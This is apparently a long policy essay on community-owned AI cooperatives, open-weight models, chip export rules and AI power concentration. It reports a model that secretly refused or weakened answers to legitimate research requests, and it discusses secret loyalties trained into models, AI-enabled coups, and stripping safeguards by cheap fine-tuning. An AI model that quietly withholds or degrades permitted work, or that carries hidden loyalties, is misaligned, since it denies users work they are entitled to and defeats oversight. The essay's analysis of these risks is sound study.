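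Researchers were furious, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, complained that the company had taken away a tool he used for his research. Anthropic apologised within a day, but it ended only the secrecy. Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Fable still refuses these requests and now visibly passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had hidden the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build.

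A fallback helps only users who know they need it. Without the system card, an organisation with typical traffic would have had to check about 10,000 of Fable's answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one that had been weakened, and it might not have recognised that answer. Comparing Fable with a trailing model wouldn't have helped much, because a weakened answer from Fable could still be better than the other model's best. Users also couldn't have compared Fable's answers with its own earlier, unrestricted ones, because the limits were there from the start.

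A cooperative that runs downloaded weights on its own machines can check that nobody has altered them. If it rents machines, it has to trust the host not to substitute a cheaper version of the model. In either case it can't rule out that the developer trained the model to hold back on certain subjects.

The remaining restriction could also affect people who build public models, because they work on training infrastructure. They can use other models for that work, but a company's own staff may have better help. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that Anthropic's real mistake was assuming the decision was its to make. Konwinski wants a research commons, funded by government and philanthropy, with enough compute to work at the frontier, but concedes that it would not match the largest companies' budgets.

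### Projects that already exist

Schneider registered the Inference Cooperative's web address in late September 2026 and had a basic imitation of ChatGPT running within a day or two, mostly by connecting existing open-source tools with the help of an AI agent. The first charter gave him all the power but required that to change once the cooperative had 50 members. Schneider writes that it reached 50 in about a month, and that members then agreed to a new charter under which they can overrule or dismiss him.

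For now, the Inference Cooperative can be a fallback for individuals but not for a hospital. Dues start at $5 a month, and every member gets $15 of credit to spend on the chatbot or on requests from their own software. Members can choose models that run in encrypted enclaves, where even the cooperative can't read their conversations, or models that run on renewable power. Many members pay $15 a month, but fifty members at that rate would bring in only $750, far too little to employ anyone full-time. A member who pays $5 and spends the whole credit gets more than they pay for, and the cooperative expects members to vote on new prices as usage grows.

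The Public AI Inference Utility has been running since September 2025. It began as an access point for Apertus and also supports other public models, including EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA. Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation fund Public AI, which compares itself to a public library. Anyone can contribute code. In theory, the utility could serve far more people than the cooperative because it doesn't depend on dues, but it needs partners to provide the computers.

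Apertus is partly a public service. *Apertus and the Messy Case for AI Sovereignty* (Hoeijmakers, 2026) describes how researchers can use it through public infrastructure. Everyone else can use it through Public AI or download it. Swiss institutions own the computer that trained it and employ the people who know how to train the next version. If every foreign AI company stopped serving Switzerland, Apertus would still run. It would be a poor substitute for a programmer's coding agent, but it could draft a letter or translate a form.

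Transkribus is the only one of these projects in which a cooperative trains its own AI. It is owned by READ-COOP, a European cooperative, and turns images of old handwriting into searchable text. *The Other AI* (Andi, 2026) reports a conversation with Melissa Torres, a READ-COOP member who knew of no other AI project under cooperative governance. Torres thought the main reason was start-up money, which Transkribus had from a large European Commission grant. The task also suits a cooperative because it is narrow, many archives need it, and librarians, archivists and volunteers have been willing to contribute work for years. Because READ-COOP trains its own AI, an archive that uses Transkribus is well protected against losing a general-purpose supplier, at least for transcription.

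Current AI has much more money but offers no comparable service yet. The non-profit launched at a summit in France in early 2025 and wants to build a free "public option" for AI. The French government gave it €100 million, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google's DeepMind and the software company Salesforce also contributed. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that commitments now exceed $400 million and that the organization hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It had only just started spending in July 2026, so the $400 million is mainly evidence of what funders want.

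Graze presents co/core, its experiment in sharing home computers, as a direct response to the June shutdown. New users get a million free tokens. When they spend tokens on a request, 95% go to the owner of the machine that processes it. The other 5% go into a central account and are divided among all active users every month, much as a consumer cooperative pays its members a dividend. Graze took the idea from older cooperatives and credit systems. Most home computers can't run the largest open-weight models, so the network could keep simple work going but not replace a frontier agent.

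### What each project depends on

The table shows who supplies four of these services.

| Service | Chips | Computers | Models | Software | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference Cooperative | Its hosts' | Rented from GreenPT and others | DeepSeek's by default | Open-source tools | Dues |
| Public AI | Its partners' | Amazon, Exoscale, public centres and others | Apertus and other public models | Open-source, with help from Amazon and Intel staff | Grants |
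| Apertus | Nvidia's | Alps, a public supercomputer | Its own | Its own, which it publishes | Swiss public institutions |
| co/core | Users' | Users' idle machines | Small open-weight models | Its own, on an open social-media protocol | Starting credits and a 5% levy on tokens |

Software is the easiest layer to replace. All of these projects use open-source code, and the Inference Cooperative and co/core accept requests in OpenAI's format. Other services can copy that format, so users can leave OpenAI without rewriting their own software.

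Computers are also fairly easy to replace if a project rents them by use. The Inference Cooperative has already added new hosts and could leave GreenPT. Donated computers are harder to replace, because another donor has to be willing to give. In *Become an Inference Partner*, Public AI promises to show that public AI can work "outside the orbit of big tech", but it lists Amazon as a partner. Losing Amazon might not close the service, because public supercomputing centres in Germany and Australia are also partners, but it could reduce the capacity available to users.

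Cooperatives could own more of the machines. Andi points to the United States in the 1930s, when private companies saw little profit in bringing electricity to the countryside and the federal government helped communities build their own grids. In 2023, 831 electricity cooperatives still served 42 million people. They have never needed to make their own turbines or transformers. A cooperative data centre could likewise buy its chips, but it would have fewer suppliers than a power company because Nvidia dominates the market. The Swiss institutions own their supercomputer but also rely on Nvidia for its chips.

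The Inference Cooperative could replace DeepSeek's model with another company's in an afternoon, but it can't train its own. The developers of Apertus and Transkribus can train their own models, which protects them if companies stop publishing theirs.

Shared AI services also depend on others for money and legal status, which is easy to overlook. The Inference Cooperative and Public AI have the same fiscal sponsor, Metagov. If Metagov got into financial trouble, both might have to find a new sponsor at once, even though they use different computers and models. Current AI hopes to provide an alternative to DeepMind's parent company, but it takes money from DeepMind. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, stresses that its backers don't expect a return. That removes pressure to make a profit, but a backer can still decline to renew its funding.

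### Open models and the owners of compute

In 2024 David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West published the best-known argument against relying on openness, in the *Nature* article *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They grant that outsiders can inspect open AI to some extent, reuse it and build on it. But anyone who wants to train a large model, or serve one to many people, still needs compute, data, skilled labour and development software. A few companies control most of these, so openness alone does not shift power away from them.

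They also argue that openness can help those companies. Free models attract customers who then rent machines to run them. Amazon can earn money from customers who pay for Claude on its cloud and from those who rent its servers to run an open-weight model. Free software also spreads a company's way of doing things. Meta developed PyTorch, which much of the field uses to build models, so Meta can easily adopt what outsiders make with it. And companies can point to their open releases when they argue against regulation.

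The first part of this argument is hard to dispute for frontier AI, but it is weaker for fallbacks, which need much less compute. The Inference Cooperative rents from small European hosts, so its members' dues don't have to go to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. But those hosts still have to buy chips, and the cooperative is far too small to affect anyone's revenue.

Download data give a mixed picture of who has gained from open models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (*Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day per model. For many results they ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses.

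Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022 but only a marginal share by 2025. The table shows how downloads of the most popular models were split by type of developer.

| Developer | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

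Much of this apparently large shift away from companies came from people who adapt models instead of training them from scratch. Three groups that convert models into more convenient formats, often by compressing them, had over 22% of downloads in the last year of the data. Their work is useful for a fallback because it lets people run models on cheaper machines. However, if one of them repackages a DeepSeek model, the download can count towards the group even though DeepSeek trained the model. Hugging Face's "community" label also doesn't mean that members have a vote. Universities and non-profits, which are more likely to build public AI, gained almost nothing.

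The shift may not last, either. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for 14% of downloads. China's overall share was 17.1% and that of the United States was 15.8%, with most of the rest going to individuals and international groups. The share of downloads going to models that disclosed their training data, a stricter measure of openness, also fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

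In Longpre and colleagues' figures, models downloaded in 2025 averaged 20.8 billion weights, but the median was 406 million. This suggests that a few users can run very large models, while most choose ones that fit on an ordinary computer. The figures don't refute Widder, Whittaker and West, because download counts don't show who owns the machines.

### Several suppliers or one

Hoeijmakers replies to this kind of argument that no country controls every layer of AI, and that trying to may be a mistake. Hoeijmakers finds it more useful to ask whether each dependency can be replaced, which means checking whether a user can change models, move work to another host and find the necessary expertise in more than one place. On this view, the Netherlands' jumble of projects might make it more resilient than Switzerland, which has one integrated system, because the failure of any one project would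 matter less.

This is a good reply for hosts and software. It also fits open-weight models today, since several companies publish good ones. But Marciniak (2026) cautions in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that models that look like alternatives may all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. They may also depend on the same government. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu compete with each other, but the Chinese government could tell all three to stop publishing, and the US government can make it harder for them to get chips. So a cooperative with three Chinese models has less protection than it seems to. Adding one from Europe or the United States would help, even if it scored lower.

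Developers can't take back weights that others have downloaded, an advantage no contract can match. In June, Anthropic could withdraw Fable because it ran the model itself. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws that had led to the government's order. Nobody could have recalled every copy of Kimi, which helps people who need a fallback but also makes misuse harder to prevent. A government can still forbid companies within its reach from hosting a model, so it matters where the copies and the machines are.

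### If new open-weight releases stopped

Suppose that from tomorrow no company ever published weights again.

After a month, the Inference Cooperative's members would notice very little. The best open-weight model would trail the products on sale by about four months instead of three. The cooperative could keep running it, connect it to current documents and train it further for particular jobs. Its most urgent task would be saving its own copies of the best models and the software that runs them, in case the sites that distribute them closed too. A 595-gigabyte model fits on an ordinary hard drive.

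After three years, the same model would be more than three years behind. A cooperative in that position today would be running something from late 2023, such as Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. That model could still summarise a meeting, sort letters or draft a translation, but it couldn't give members an agent that reliably finishes a day's programming. People's idea of essential work would also have changed. If a city had let its planning staff go because agents were processing applications, an old chatbot couldn't serve as a fallback.

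Public bodies could limit the damage if they kept publishing models. If they stayed two years behind the frontier, which is about where Apertus seems to be, their models would overtake the companies' old models after 21 months. From then on, the lag behind the frontier would stop growing.

| Time since the halt | Lag with old company models only | Lag if public bodies keep publishing |
|---|---|---|
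| None | 3 months | 3 months |
| One month | 4 months | 4 months |
| 21 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Three years | 39 months | 24 months |

Apertus and Olmo are more valuable as insurance than their test scores suggest. Few people would choose them over Kimi today, but if companies stopped publishing model weights, the developers of Apertus and Olmo would still have the data, code and experience to train another model. Training should also keep getting cheaper, though perhaps more slowly than before, since part of the saving comes from better methods, which companies might stop publishing too. Public developers learn from companies' open models, so they could fall further behind without new ones.

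A cooperative could prepare for this by paying a small share of its income to a public developer. The payments might look like a waste for years, since better models would still be free. A group of universities could justify the cost more easily than a club with $750 a month.

### The rule on remote access to chips

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 makes a slower version of this more likely. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad because they couldn't freely import them. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the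 time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

A cooperative can keep using the weights it has, because the rule covers who rents the chips, not which model runs on them. But the next model may arrive later. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, and each is three months behind the frontier at release, a cooperative that relies on Moonshot is three to nine months behind, with an average of six. If Moonshot releases one a year, the cooperative is three to 15 months behind, with an average of nine. Less compute might also make each new model weaker. Switching to DeepSeek or Zhipu may not help much, because the rule applies to them too. It would not affect American and European developers of open-weight models.

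The rule also applies to data centres outside the United States. A European host that rents chips to both a Chinese developer and a cooperative might have to apply for a licence or drop the developer, and losing a large customer might lead it to raise prices for the others. The rule doesn't stop a cooperative from renting chips in Switzerland. But its hosts' Nvidia chips are subject to US export law, as Fable was in June, so moving to Europe protects it more from Amazon than from the US government. Machines already installed would keep running under most new restrictions, and a public supercomputer such as Alps could keep training models until its chips wore out.

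## Which forms of power depend on having the best model

A fallback only has to do its job well enough. Translating a hospital letter is a threshold task, meaning that once a model does it accurately, a better model adds little. The patient also gets the same benefit whatever model anyone else has. In a contest, by contrast, the result depends on being better than a rival. A program that takes a millisecond to trade shares loses to one that takes half a millisecond.

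If a cooperative's model can do a threshold task, a frontier company can't gain power over the members by withholding its model for that task. But in a contest, withholding the better model can decide the result. Cyber conflict, financial markets, political persuasion and weapons development all have a large element of contest.

Many fields contain both threshold tasks and contests. A trailing model can explain a tenancy agreement or draft a simple will, but if a landlord and tenant go to court, the side with the better legal model may have an advantage. Keeping a clinic's records requires only an adequate model, but protecting them from hackers is a contest. Grant applications are also contests, because there are fewer grants than applicants and an adequate application can lose to a better one.

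A lead also stops mattering when performance reaches a ceiling. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. They warn that the first company to reach such a ceiling can still keep its customers by building the model into products people already use.

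### Old abilities for followers, new ones for leaders

Pilz and colleagues also explain how followers can keep gaining abilities without ever catching up. In their model, a developer's performance is

p = f(i)

where i is the money spent on training compute and f converts that money into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so f rises over time, with two effects.

The access effect is that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys more performance. A developer with $1,000 in 2021 would probably have trained a better program rather than repeat the 2017 result 200 times.

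The paper describes how a hypothetical "Capability X" spreads. The biggest spenders get it first, then companies with moderate budgets, and finally individuals and research collectives. By then, the biggest spenders have newer capabilities. Community-owned projects can therefore expect to get most of today's abilities eventually, but a frontier company may have each one to itself for a while. That period can begin with little warning, because abilities sometimes appear suddenly after a small increase in compute.

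This simple version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. But the biggest spenders have increased their budgets faster than others and keep some of their methods secret. Both widen the lead, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in a longer version of the paper. The third assumption is also wrong, but this helps followers, because they can download the weights that companies publish.

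Even published methods may help the leading developers more than small ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) distinguishes methods that save compute at any scale from methods that help mainly in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, may be the most important example of the second kind. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates its benefit at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. A small developer can copy such a method for free and still benefit much less from it.

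### What a six-month lag costs

If capability doubles every d months and a follower is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d).

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a three-month lag | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Four months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Month | 8 times | 64 times |

A developer that copies every advance six months later still falls further behind in capability if progress speeds up. If capability doubled every four months, the leading model would be 64 times as capable as a public model two years behind it.

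These numbers are only illustrative, because no benchmark measures capability in units that can double. If capability is the amount of useful work a model gets out of a given set of chips, a 2.8-fold advantage means the leader gets as much done with 100 chips as the follower does with 280.

Economists have a standard formula for turning an advantage like this into a chance of winning a contest:

chance that the leader wins = r^m / (r^m + 1)

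Here r is the leader's advantage, and m is how decisive that advantage is in a given kind of contest. If m is 1, a leader who is 1.4 times ahead wins 59% of the time, and one who is 2.8 times ahead wins 74% of the time. If m is 3, the figures are 74% and 96%. The kind of contest can therefore matter as much as the lag.

The formula assumes a single contest with one winner, between two sides that are equal except for their models. But frontier companies usually have more chips as well. If the leader has a model 2.8 times better and ten times the chips, it has a 28-fold advantage and wins 97% of the time even when m is 1. The formula also overstates the weaker side's chances when its model can't do the task at all, because it never puts them at zero.

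The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a hospital's defences use a model 1.4 times better than the attacker's and stop 59% of attacks. If the attacker tries ten times and the attempts are independent, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Even with a 64-fold advantage, the hospital would have a 14% chance of a break-in over those ten attempts. Because one success is enough, an attacker who can keep trying may break in with a trailing model even when the defender has the best one.

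### How a small group could use a lead

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues in detail that frontier AI could let a few people seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace both, so plotters would no longer need their cooperation. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, adds slower routes to power through wealth and control of information. Both discuss AI that surpasses human experts in the abilities needed to seize power, and neither treats such a seizure as certain.

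A trailing independent model would be little help against a group with exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities. Companies may never release the models that are best at hacking or designing weapons. Within a company, access could shrink from thousands of employees to a few executives as AI takes over the employees' research. Forethought argues that once AI speeds up its own development, even a few months between internal use and public release could mean an enormous gap in capability. Someone with access to the internal model might break into many military systems at once, or secretly design and build weapons. A trailing model could find and fix some of the easier security flaws in advance, but it couldn't be relied on to find those that only the frontier model can find.

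Another route to power hardly depends on model quality. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson imagines a US president who insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief and has enough political support to get this approved. The plan is obvious, so the president doesn't need a brilliant AI strategist. An equally good or better model wouldn't help opponents much, because they can't install their own software on the government's robots. The outcome would depend on law and on who approves the software. Even frontier AI would not be a check in this case, which weakens the idea that community-owned AI fails as a check only because it trails the frontier.

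Community-owned AI could do more about secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might train a model to serve them personally while appearing to serve everybody, then have it build the same loyalty into its successors. If those successors ran military systems, they could carry out a coup on command. Forethought worries that outside auditors would miss the loyalty because their own AI would be weaker than the company's. Public bodies with a model behind the frontier would also struggle to detect it, but they could limit the potential harm by using their own model wherever it is good enough, such as for maintaining an electoral register.

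The replacement would have to be independent in its training as well as its hosting. A cooperative that runs DeepSeek's weights also runs whatever DeepSeek trained into them. The published training data of Apertus and Olmo helps because, as 80,000 Hours notes, unusual training data might reveal a secret loyalty. Davidson also points out that a better test for secret loyalties could be invented years later and run on a stored copy of an old model. A public archive of old open weights might therefore discourage their developers from training in a secret loyalty, but it would not cover closed models, which a company can delete.

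### Outgrowing the world and biased advice

A company or country might also become so rich that nobody could resist it. According to 80,000 Hours, about half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, goes to paying for human labour. An AI developer with a temporary monopoly could collect much of that money, invest it and keep growing faster than everyone else until it owned almost everything.

Suppose a country starts with half of the world economy and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world grows by 5%. Its share reaches 99% in just over seven years. Now suppose the others get the same technology and follow the same growth path one year behind. The leader's share then settles at two-thirds, because its output stays twice that of everyone else combined. That is still a great deal of power, but the rest of the world keeps a third of the economy instead of 1%.

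80,000 Hours lists several conditions that make it less likely that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. The country would have to start with more than half of world GDP, accept losses from reduced trade, and keep its technology from spreading. It would also have to set aside the worry that a faction inside it might later do the same to everybody else. An independent trailing model works directly against the need for secrecy, and only has to let other countries grow. But those countries would also need chips, energy and factories, and if AI could double an economy in a year, a model two years behind would leave them with only a fifth of the total.

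An independent service that trails the frontier could probably do more about biased advice than about any other danger. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, people ask their AI assistants about a merger between the two leading AI companies. The assistants, made by those same companies, argue persuasively for the merger. A library or cooperative that offered a model with a different owner could at least give people a second opinion. That model wouldn't need to detect every slant, because disagreement between the two assistants would give the user a reason to look further.

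This protection has gaps. An independent model trained on a frontier company's answers may have the same slant. People also have to use the independent model, and a frontier model might produce more convincing arguments for the wrong conclusion. There is little evidence on whether persuasion requires the best model. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to post arguments, under the pretense of being human, on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Speaking from memory, Davidson told AXRP that the AI's results were close to the top percentile of human commenters. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, observed that Zurich is not among the leading AI institutions. If people without a frontier laboratory can get such results, having the best model may help less with persuasion than with hacking, although a much stronger model could still be more persuasive.

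### Why the best model may not be enough

Davidson considers it "a lot less clear" that a head of state could stage a coup through exclusive access to a superior model alone. He expects they would use it mainly for advice on how to put loyal AI into the armed forces. Deploying it there would require purchases, legal authority and the cooperation of many people. A company would have an even harder time, because it would need hidden control over hundreds of different military systems that interact in complicated ways.

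The contest formula gives a rough idea of how much these hurdles matter. Suppose a group has to win five separate contests to take power, perhaps against a court, a legislature, the army, its own staff and the press. With a 2.8-fold advantage and m equal to 1, it wins each contest 74% of the time but all five only 22% of the time. With a 64-fold advantage, it wins all five 93% of the time. Institutions are therefore a good defence against a moderate lead but not an enormous one. The calculation assumes that the contests are independent, but a group that has won over the army will find the courts much easier.

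History offers some support for the idea that superior strength doesn't decide coups. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson explains such cases with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and avoid a bloodbath, so a coup succeeds when they all expect it to succeed. Plotters seize radio stations to create that expectation. Two-thirds of an army might oppose the coup and still go along with it, because no soldier knows how many others oppose it.

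People who oppose a coup therefore need a way to find out that they are in the majority. Passing on reliable messages, translating them and checking rumours against known facts are mostly threshold tasks. An independent service could do them with an old model, as long as the plotters couldn't shut it down. This seems to me the most promising way for a trailing system to protect people against someone with a better one. The protection has serious limits, though, because plotters with better AI could break into the service or flood it with false messages, and if robots had replaced the soldiers, fewer people's refusal would matter.

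In some kinds of work, having more groups can also make up for having worse models. If ten groups each have a model and the leader's is 2.8 times better, the groups together have a 78% chance of winning when m is 1, assuming that they coordinate perfectly and their efforts add up. That chance would fall to 26% if the leader also had ten times as many chips as each group. Efforts add up in tasks like checking a thousand government contracts for corruption, but not in chess, where ten average players consulting one another would still lose to a grandmaster.

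80,000 Hours recommends building AI tools that help people reason and coordinate, but it admits that even its full list of proposals might not solve the problem.

It also grants that automated research may not produce a runaway lead. AI systems that design better AI systems could in principle keep speeding up progress. But if the best ideas show their value only in large training runs, as Epoch AI's comparison of methods suggests, then a laboratory needs more chips to test them, however many automated researchers it has. Capability might then keep doubling yearly instead of monthly, and a six-month lag would mean a 1.4-fold gap in capability instead of a 64-fold one. The gap would be smaller but would remain, because the reliance on large runs would still favour the companies with the most chips.

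### Sharing the best models

Davidson and his co-authors would not rely on trailing alternatives. They want several institutions to have access to the frontier itself, under rules that depend on the ability in question:

- The public should get AI that is good at strategy and general intellectual work wherever possible. If that is too risky, trusted outsiders should get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives.
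- People who secure critical systems should get strong hacking abilities first, while several parties monitor what they do with them.
- Developers should share the ability to do AI research with employees from many teams and with auditors, so that no small group can build in a loyalty that others can't detect.
- Nobody should share weapons-design abilities widely, but several government bodies should oversee them.

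Community bodies could be among the recipients, at least for strategy. Forethought's list of possible trusted outsiders includes civil society groups, academics, journalists, auditors, foreign governments and legislators from several parties. A federation of universities would be a more plausible recipient than a small chatbot cooperative, because it has security staff and people who could evaluate a model. It could look for hidden bias, compare the frontier model's advice with that of older models and tell the public what new systems can do.

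Access to the model wouldn't be enough on its own. Forethought notes that the advantage remains concentrated if one group has most of the compute needed to get the best results. A university with a thousand queries a day can't check a company that runs a million copies of the model. The company could also cut off the university's access as soon as the university criticized it, unless a law or a binding contract prevented that.

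The second part of the remedy is to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Forethought wants this especially for the military, so that one supplier's hidden loyalties would not be enough for a coup. The suppliers also have to avoid using the same project's AI to design their products, or they might all inherit the same loyalty. A public laboratory could be one of these suppliers, but no army will accept much weaker systems for combat, and projects can monitor each other properly only if they have similar capabilities. Davidson still thinks people or less powerful AIs might notice obvious flaws when they review a stronger system's designs. A public laboratory that trails the frontier could do this review, though it would miss the more sophisticated tricks.

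### The dispute over Mythos

Anthropic has already tried a limited form of shared access. In April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave about 50 organisations access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. By early June those organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries.

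Some of the new partners were non-profits that maintain widely used software, so organisations other than companies and governments can get access to frontier models. But Anthropic chose them because an attack on their code could be catastrophic, not so that they could oversee Anthropic. They also had to meet its security requirements.

Giving hacking abilities to defenders first is close to what Forethought recommends. The main difference is that one company, Anthropic, decided who counted as a defender. *Glasswing exposed a governance gap* argues that this gave Anthropic effective control over access to strategically important technology.

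In June the US government showed that it could overrule Anthropic's decisions about who could use its models. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the export order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American firms Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the earlier preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. The government then allowed more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) notes that the announcement came on the same day as the limited release of a new OpenAI model. Although hundreds of organisations had shared access, those outside the United States had no dependable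 right to it.

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a US think tank, argues that such restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and agencies without making software much safer. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but calls for governments to put more effort into repairing weak systems and to keep supporting open models. The Trump administration had instead proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

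The argument for repair is strong because it makes cybersecurity less dependent on who has the best model. Even an attacker with the best model can't use a flaw that has been fixed. Anthropic agrees that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. Community projects that maintain software could do much of this work if they had enough money and people, and models behind the frontier could help with the simpler repairs. But new models will find new flaws, so the work will have to continue.

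The restriction had value as a head start. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and the Stimson Center expected an open version within a year. Epoch AI later estimated that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which is at the early end of Anthropic's range. Publishing the weights in April would have ended Anthropic's exclusive control of the model, but would also have given it to attackers before defenders had repaired anything, and nobody could have reversed that.

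Over the same months, Anthropic, and later the US government, gained an ability that they could grant or deny to everyone else. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a June 2026 letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts that some limits on hacking and bioweapons are justified. It also reports that businesses and governments are now working harder to get AI that nobody else can shut off. Open-weight models would give them that, but with the usual lag behind the frontier. If ENISA had relied on one in June, it could have kept working through the shutdown, but without the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

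## Whether community-owned AI mainly spreads capabilities

An objection to community-owned AI is that it spreads dangerous abilities, much as publishing the weights of Mythos would have done, without even weakening the companies at the frontier:

1. Community projects tend to publish their models' weights.
2. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards.
3. More people therefore gain dangerous abilities.
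4. Publishing changes neither who leads nor why companies race.
5. So community-owned AI adds risk and leaves power as concentrated as before.

### Owning a model without publishing it

Public developers tend to release downloadable weights, as they did for Apertus, Olmo and BLOOM. The Inference Cooperative instead serves models that companies have already published and releases none of its own. If it trained a model, its members could vote to keep the weights on the cooperative's servers.

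The organisation that publishes a model is often not the one that serves it. The non-profit Current AI has built a chatbot, Alpha Chat, on top of Apertus, and EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* stresses that the university does not operate it. In the canton of Ticino, Apertus powers an in-house service that translates sensitive government documents, according to Xu and colleagues. That service gives no new ability to anyone outside the government, and although Ticino needed a copy of the weights to run it, the weights did not have to be public.

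A cooperative that runs its own model can block dangerous requests, suspend a member who abuses the service and fix a flaw for everyone at once. It can do much less of this when members use encrypted enclaves, as some in the Inference Cooperative do. The model may still refuse a request, but nobody would notice if a member tried a hundred different wordings. Members would have to decide how much supervision to accept in exchange for safety.

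Keeping the weights private would also make a model less useful as a check than a public one, because outsiders couldn't search it for secret loyalties or keep a copy in case the developer closed. The developer would also have to guard the weights. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but warned that the industry's security may not stop sophisticated attackers. A small cooperative's weights would probably be easier to steal than OpenAI's, though thieves would have less reason to try.

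### What happens to safeguards after release

Nobody can recall published weights. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but determined users can find another copy. Developers also can't make people install a corrected version.

Removing safeguards takes little effort. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safeguards by training it further on ten examples of bad behaviour, for less than $0.20. They did this to an open model and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, to one of OpenAI's closed models. Closed models are also vulnerable if a company lets customers retrain them, but the company can watch for such attacks and close the attacker's account.

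Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately trained to lack safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss alone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that people can also weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model on ordinary, harmless data. This should worry public developers because they want people to adapt their models.

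Bengio and colleagues say that leaving dangerous material out of the training data can be ten times as effective against hostile retraining as adding defences later, although it may also remove useful knowledge. Casper estimates that the best current techniques withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of such retraining. The Apertus team could filter its data this way because it chooses what to train on, but a cooperative that downloads a model from DeepSeek can't.

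### What a trailing model adds

A model without safeguards is dangerous only if it can help someone do harm, and publishing it makes matters worse only if that person had nothing equally good before. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For an attacker who always picks the best tool available, a rough formula is

added ability = new model's ability − ability of the best tool already available, or zero if that is negative

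By this measure, Apertus 1.5 adds almost nothing in most fields, because even small downloadable models from companies outperform it. An attacker who wanted a free model would choose Qwen or Kimi.

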